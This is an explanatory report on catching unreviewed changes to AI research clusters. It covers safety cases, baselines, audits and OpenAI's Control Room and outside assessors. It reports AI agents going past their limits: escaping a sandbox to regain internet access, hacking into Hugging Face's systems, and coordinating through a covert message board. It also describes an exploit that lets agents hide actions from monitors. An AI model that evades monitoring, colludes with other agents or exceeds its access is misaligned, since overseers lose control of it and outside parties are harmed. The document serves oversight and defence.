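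In later tests, OpenAI found more errors that had been present from the start. According to Engadget, agents that OpenAI had told to attack its safeguards found flaws in the virtual machines that separate jobs from their hosts. OpenAI says it has fixed these flaws.

### What carries over to an AI cluster

In several of these cases, the people making the decision didn't know an important fact that someone else knew. FAA flight-test staff knew MCAS had become stronger, and BAE's engineers knew how many hazards they had left open. A team at OpenAI had seen the message board more than a month before the evaluations resumed. On a cluster, the screener should therefore see recent alerts and incident reports about a component as well as the proposer's description of the change.

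Past success also misled people in both cases. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years and OpenAI's sandbox had passed its tests, but neither record covered the conditions that later caused problems.

The older cases are less useful for estimating how often screening fails, because investigators studied them only after something went wrong. The Inspector General's office estimated that American nuclear operators carried out about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year, but it did not estimate how many reached the wrong answer. Dozens of other plants had replaced their steam generators under the same rule as San Onofre, so one failure does not show that the rule usually fails.

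AI clusters also change much more often than reactors. An American reactor had about 475 screenings and five full evaluations a year, or roughly one evaluation for every 95 screenings. The hypothetical cluster, with 1,000 changes a month, would have 12,000 screenings a year and, at the same rate, about 126 full evaluations. But the example assumed that 2 per cent of changes, or 240 a year, were material, so at least 114 material changes would go without a full evaluation even if the screeners selected only material changes for evaluation.

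There is also less time to correct mistakes at a cluster. The Nimrod flew for about 17 years with its permanent refuelling equipment before the fire, and San Onofre's Unit 3 ran for about a year before the leak. OpenAI's agents regained internet access on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems three days later. A nuclear regulator that inspects a plant's changes every three years could have caught a problem like the Nimrod's, but inspections that far apart would usually come long after the harm at a cluster.

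The largest difference is that a steam generator tube wears out through physical processes, whereas an AI agent can search for the weakest point and tell other agents where it is. Suppose a flaw is so obscure that only one agent in 1,000 would find it. If 1,000 agents try independently, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one finds it. If they share a message board, all of them can then use the flaw. Engineers who treat an obscure flaw as an unlikely equipment fault will greatly underestimate the risk.

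Models also make it harder to return to an approved baseline. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, it erased the message board. Agents soon set up a new one, but they were running a model that had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI thinks this training reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident, so rebuilding the service did not restore the earlier conditions. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of that model and models derived from it.

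An aircraft fire destroys much of the evidence, but a developer can keep a transcript of every run on a cluster and search it again when new questions arise. Anthropic found its incidents this way, months after the first had happened. Unlike the crew of a burning aircraft, a developer can also stop a suspicious job while it investigates.

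## How can an unreviewed change be prevented or found?

A cluster operator can block many unreviewed changes by refusing to run any job that doesn't match the approved configuration. Some will still get through because a screener misjudged them or a model made them without telling anyone, so the operator also has to look for them. Most of the methods below come from other industries or follow from the failures already described. OpenAI has publicly described using only a few of them.

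### The baseline and the inventory

The review chain starts with a baseline, the recorded configuration that managers approved. For the invented cluster, the baseline would include the perimeter's rules, the sandbox version, the approved services, the monitor's threshold and every model's hacking score. Software can calculate a hash for each file, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. Comparing these hashes with the baseline's every few minutes would reveal a host that an engineer had restored with an old sandbox.

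A hash can't distinguish a harmless edit from a dangerous one, so someone has to look at each difference or write further checks that can. A match means only that the file is the same as when managers approved it, so the comparison would not reveal a mistake in the version they approved.

The operator also has to prevent anyone who might alter the cluster from editing the baseline. Otherwise, an agent with administrator access could change both a setting and the record of it. OpenAI recommends write-once storage for agents' transcripts, according to The Indian Express, and such storage would suit a baseline too.

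The next step is an inventory of components. Engineers working from memory may forget some, so the operator should build the inventory from the running cluster and compare independent sources. For example, the scheduler lists jobs, and the network's switches record which addresses send traffic. If an address sends traffic but belongs to no listed job or service, the operator should find out why.

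According to The Insider, OpenAI constantly checks whether anyone is running models outside Control Room. A check like this would miss the software mirror in the first invented cluster, because the mirror runs no model. The traffic comparison would reveal the mirror the first time it fetched a package.

### Linking each assumption to a component

For each assumption or claim in the safety case, the operator then records which components in the inventory could make it false and how to check them.

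| Assumption or claim | Components it depends on | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The perimeter blocks every direct route to the internet | Firewall rules, DNS settings | Compare them with the baseline; scan from inside the cluster |
| No shared service contacts the internet for a job | Package service, internet cache, every other service | Attack each service after every update |
| No model is stronger than the models in the break-out tests | Every checkpoint in use | Repeat the hacking tests at set points in training |
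| The monitor catches at least 87 per cent of misbehaviour | The monitor, its threshold, the log format, the models it watches | Repeat the monitor's tests when any of these changes |
| Staff do not connect equipment outside the approved process | Cables and sockets in the machine rooms | Inspect the rooms; look for unknown hardware on the network |

With these links, software would alert the owner of the monitoring claim before an edit like the earlier deletion of log fields took effect. It can also trace indirect dependencies. If monitoring depends on the log format and containment depends on monitoring, an edit to the log format also puts the containment claim in question.

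Links can be too broad to help. Every claim depends in some way on the hosts' operating system, so linking claims to it would alert everyone to every patch. Links work better when they record the specific property a claim depends on. For example, if the monitor needs only the command and destination fields, engineers can delete the field for a job's display name without alerting anybody.

Missing links are harder to deal with. Before OpenAI's agents started using the package service as a message board, an engineer would have had little reason to link that service to a claim that agents cannot communicate. Break-out tests can help, because each new route the testers find shows the operator another component to link.

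Some components are outside the operator's control. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which may change without notice. If the supplier doesn't announce updates, the operator has to test the service regularly to find out whether it still behaves the same way.

### What a link to an approved case proves

When a researcher launches a job, software can check it against the envelope. On the invented cluster, the software would look up the job's services, sandbox version and privileges, and the hacking score for its exact checkpoint, and would block the job if there was no score.

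OpenAI's rule that agentic research jobs must be linked to an approved safety case is a weaker check, at least as Raj describes it. The link shows that somebody chose an approved case for the job, but not that the job matches it. Someone may have edited the linked job or changed a shared service, as already described. The researcher may also have chosen the wrong case, such as one written for jobs without web tools, or the model may have become more capable during training than the case allows.

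Control Room's later checks don't appear to catch these problems. According to Raj, a job loses its authorisation when someone or something sends a request to terminate it, not when it stops matching its safety case. OpenAI may have other checks that it hasn't described.

An operator could strengthen the link by tying the job's ID to a hash of its code, configuration and starting checkpoint. If the researcher edited the job, the old ID would stop working and the job would have to pass the launch check again. Research workloads change often, so there would be many repeat checks, but software could clear most edits within seconds and send only those that break a condition to a person.

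This doesn't work for a model's weights during reinforcement learning, because they change at every training step. Instead, the operator has to set a limit on the model's test scores and keep testing. If a model scores 50 on the hacking tests, the limit is 60 and the score has never risen by more than two points a day, the operator could wait up to five days before the next test. The schedule needs a margin, because a sudden jump in ability could take the model past the limit before then.

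### Expiry dates and reopening

An expiry date on the safety case limits how long a missed change can go unreviewed. In the screening example, two material changes a month went into use unreviewed. If reviewers re-examined the whole case once a year and found all of them, an average of 12 unreviewed changes would be in place. The same review every three months would reduce the average to three.

The review has to be thorough, however. If each quarterly review found only half of the missed changes, the average number still undetected would settle at nine. Reviewers who simply renewed the old approval would find none, so the expiry date would not help.

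If the whole cluster's safety case expired on one day, every job would have to stop, and managers would be under great pressure to extend it. The operator could instead stagger the expiry dates by module, so that containment expires in March and monitoring in April, for example. Only jobs that depend on an expired module would then have to stop.

An incident should reopen the safety case early. OpenAI's July account of its model for long tasks shows what this might involve. OpenAI wrote new tests and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around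 the safeguards.

OpenAI collected new evidence before it restored access, which is better than assuming that a fix works. But the replay was a limited test, since the model did not necessarily try the same things again and OpenAI graded the results itself. OpenAI has also kept adjusting the safeguards to interrupt users less often. It says this does not weaken them, but each adjustment changes a monitor that it has already approved, so it should compare the current version with the one it tested before it restored access.

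Reopening an entire safety case after every incident could be impractical. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the Hugging Face hack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The links between assumptions and components would let a developer reopen only the affected claims. After an alert like the one in June, only the jobs whose safety depends on isolation would have to pause until named people reapproved them.

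### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a management system that would help a developer write a safety case and then revise it, partly automatically, as the AI system changes. Its two main parts are Checkable Safety Arguments, which are written in a form that software can compare with the AI system's current state, and Safety Performance Indicators, which are live measurements attached to claims in the safety case.

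On the invented cluster, an indicator could be the share of planted misbehaviour that the monitor catches each week, with a pass mark of 87 per cent. If the share fell to 84 per cent, software would mark the monitoring claim and any claim that relies on it as unsupported, and alert the people who approved the case. Because nobody would have to propose a change first, the method could catch an unannounced update by a supplier, or a model that had learned to misbehave in a less familiar way.

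Measurements are less useful for finding changes that have not yet had any effect. If an engineer opens a route to the internet and no job has used it, the number of outside connections is still zero. The operator would need the baseline comparison to find the route before a job uses it.

Indicators also produce false alarms. Suppose the monitor catches 90 per cent of misbehaviour, the operator plants 500 new examples each week, and an alarm sounds when the measured rate falls below 87 per cent. This will happen by chance about one week in a hundred. If the true rate dropped to 85 per cent, the alarm would sound in nearly nine weeks out of ten. This is a good test by itself, but a cluster with 50 independent, equally reliable indicators would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in any week. Staff who got used to ignoring false alarms might ignore a real one.

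In January 2026 Lee and colleagues took the idea further by tying the claims in their reusable templates to live measurements and adding triggers for updating the case. They also describe three tools that could work together:

- A builder updates the safety case automatically each time developers change the design or test the system.
- A validator helps a government body or accredited third party check that the evidence is authentic and the controls still work.
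- A registry stores the versions that have passed this check.

The registry could be especially helpful for finding unreviewed changes on a cluster. An auditor could compare two versions of the safety case and ask to see the review behind each difference. The auditor would still have to compare the latest version with the running cluster, because an unreviewed change may not appear in any version.

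Cârlan and co-authors demonstrated their system on a safety case template for offensive cyber capabilities. Lee and colleagues applied theirs to an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. These examples show that people can write such cases, but a tender evaluator doesn't have hundreds of changing jobs or agents that try to escape.

OpenAI's Control Room is running on a real research cluster, but outsiders know little about how well it works. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent results and no figures on how often it has used the system to stop jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms.

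| Method | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Linking agentic jobs to approved cases | OpenAI requires it |
| Stopping jobs centrally | OpenAI uses it, without published independent results |
| Looking for models outside the central system | OpenAI says it does this constantly |
| Storing transcripts where nobody can alter them | OpenAI recommends it |
| Building new tests after an incident | OpenAI did this for its long-task model and graded the results itself |
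| Revising a safety case partly automatically | Cârlan and co-authors produced a worked example |
| Templates with update triggers | Lee and colleagues applied them to a government system |
| Tracing every assumption to a component; ending a cluster's approval on a set date | Proposals for clusters, based on practice elsewhere |

### What a random audit can find

An audit can look for changes that the automatic checks missed. Suppose a cluster runs N workloads, k of them contain an unreviewed change, and an auditor picks n at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the changed workloads is:

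1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n workloads from N. With 200 workloads and a sample of 20, the formula gives these results:

| Workloads with an unreviewed change | Chance that a sample of 20 includes one | Sample needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 190 |
| 5 | 41% | 90 |
| 20 | 89% | 27 |

A random audit is good at detecting a widespread habit of skipping reviews but poor at finding a single bad change, which may be enough to make a cluster's safety claim false. The table also assumes that the auditor recognises every unreviewed change in the sample. If the auditor recognised only 80 per cent of them, the chance of finding a single unreviewed change would fall from 10 per cent to 8 per cent.

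Repeating the audit helps find changes that last. Inspecting a new random sample of 20 workloads every month would have a 72 per cent chance of including the changed one within a year. Inspecting the workloads in a fixed rotation would reach it within ten months, but researchers would know when to expect the auditor. Both methods are too slow for an incident like the Hugging Face hack, which unfolded within days.

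Auditors can improve their chances by sampling where changes are more likely. Say that 30 of the 200 workloads changed last month, and the auditor takes all 20 samples from those. If the unreviewed change is definitely in that group, the chance of finding it rises to 67 per cent. If the change has only an 80 per cent chance of being in that group, the chance of finding it is 53 per cent.

This targeted audit is more likely to find the change than a random one as long as the group of 30 workloads, which is 15 per cent of the cluster, has more than a 15 per cent chance of containing it. The audit fails if the auditor takes the list of changed workloads from the official change log and the engineer never logged the change, so the list should come from comparing the running cluster with last month's. It is still sensible to keep a few random samples. With 15 samples from the changed group and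 five from the other 170 workloads, the chance of finding the change is about 41 per cent, but researchers can't assume that an old workload will escape inspection.

It also makes sense to concentrate on the components that could do the most damage. Suppose the cluster also has ten shared services, each used by all 200 workloads. A random sample of 20 from the 210 components would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including any particular service. If the auditor instead checks all ten services and ten random workloads, the chance of finding a particular changed workload falls to 5 per cent, but a changed service is certain to be inspected. Most operators should accept that trade, because a bad service could affect every workload.

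Auditors can sample decisions as well as workloads. In the earlier example, proposers called 982 of the month's 1,000 changes minor, but two of those were material. An auditor who checked 100 of the 982 at random would have a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one. Finding none would be weak reassurance, since the 982 could easily include a couple of dozen material changes.

### OpenAI's outside assessors

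The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a review that METR and Redwood Research did between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and a possible way for coding agents to act with their users' full permissions.

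The review also shows how quickly an audit can go out of date. It covered the monitoring system as of 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. The evaluators published their findings on 22 October. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations to assess its work from the inside. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi quotes the terms in detail.

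| Assessor | What it will study | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
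| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | Selected models, tests and results, safety case documents, some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training runs | Its own researchers work within OpenAI and analyse the models with its tools |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. Apollo will assess four claims:

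- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
- Demanding tests and simulated attacks do not lead them to do it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

A safety case might make these claims, so Apollo's findings could directly support or undermine it. The claim about internal use is the most demanding, because it would be false if the monitors missed a few attempts.

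Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. The two organisations hope to follow it with about eight weeks of further work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release models. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover monitoring, but have not agreed on its scope.

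The assessors can't publish everything they learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This improves on the summer review, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Transluce won't be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

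### The dispute over access

In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes several researchers who think the new programme falls well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's Slack messages.

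Apollo's team can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back".

OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements about things they learn informally. The company also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September.

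thezvi welcomes the four choices and calls the work valuable, but concludes that the access is "nothing like employee level". That criticism seems right. A temporary visitor who can talk to selected colleagues and can't read ordinary workplace messages doesn't have an employee's access. The programme could still produce better evidence about OpenAI's models than the public has now, particularly if the company accepts unfavourable findings.

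### Could the assessors see changes between reviews?

The assessors could detect some changes to models. METR can compare checkpoints from the same run and may find that a model began to misbehave partway through. Apollo has access to records of interventions in training and might find that someone altered a run in a way that rewarded deception. Goodfire could notice a change in a model's internals during training, although its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

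They are much less likely to see a change to the cluster. None of the four has the stated task of comparing the running network, sandboxes and shared services with an approved baseline. Transluce will receive safety case documents, but it is studying the company's alignment tests. If an engineer loosened a network rule the week after a safety review, all four could finish their work without finding the change. thezvi similarly complains that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

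The limits on conversations can also make an unreviewed change harder to find. An assessor who could talk to anyone, or search Slack, might have learned of the agents' message board from the team that noticed it in May. Under the current terms, an employee who notices an unrecorded change but isn't on the approved list can't discuss it with Apollo without OpenAI finding out. Some may stay quiet, especially since the company reportedly fired Korbak and two colleagues for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety.

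An assessor looking for unreviewed changes would need different access from the four assessors in the pilot. It would need to read the baseline, the change log and the live configuration, choose its own samples, and return at short notice after the first inspection. OpenAI could grant this access for the network and shared services without revealing how it trains its models, which should ease some of its concern about trade secrets.
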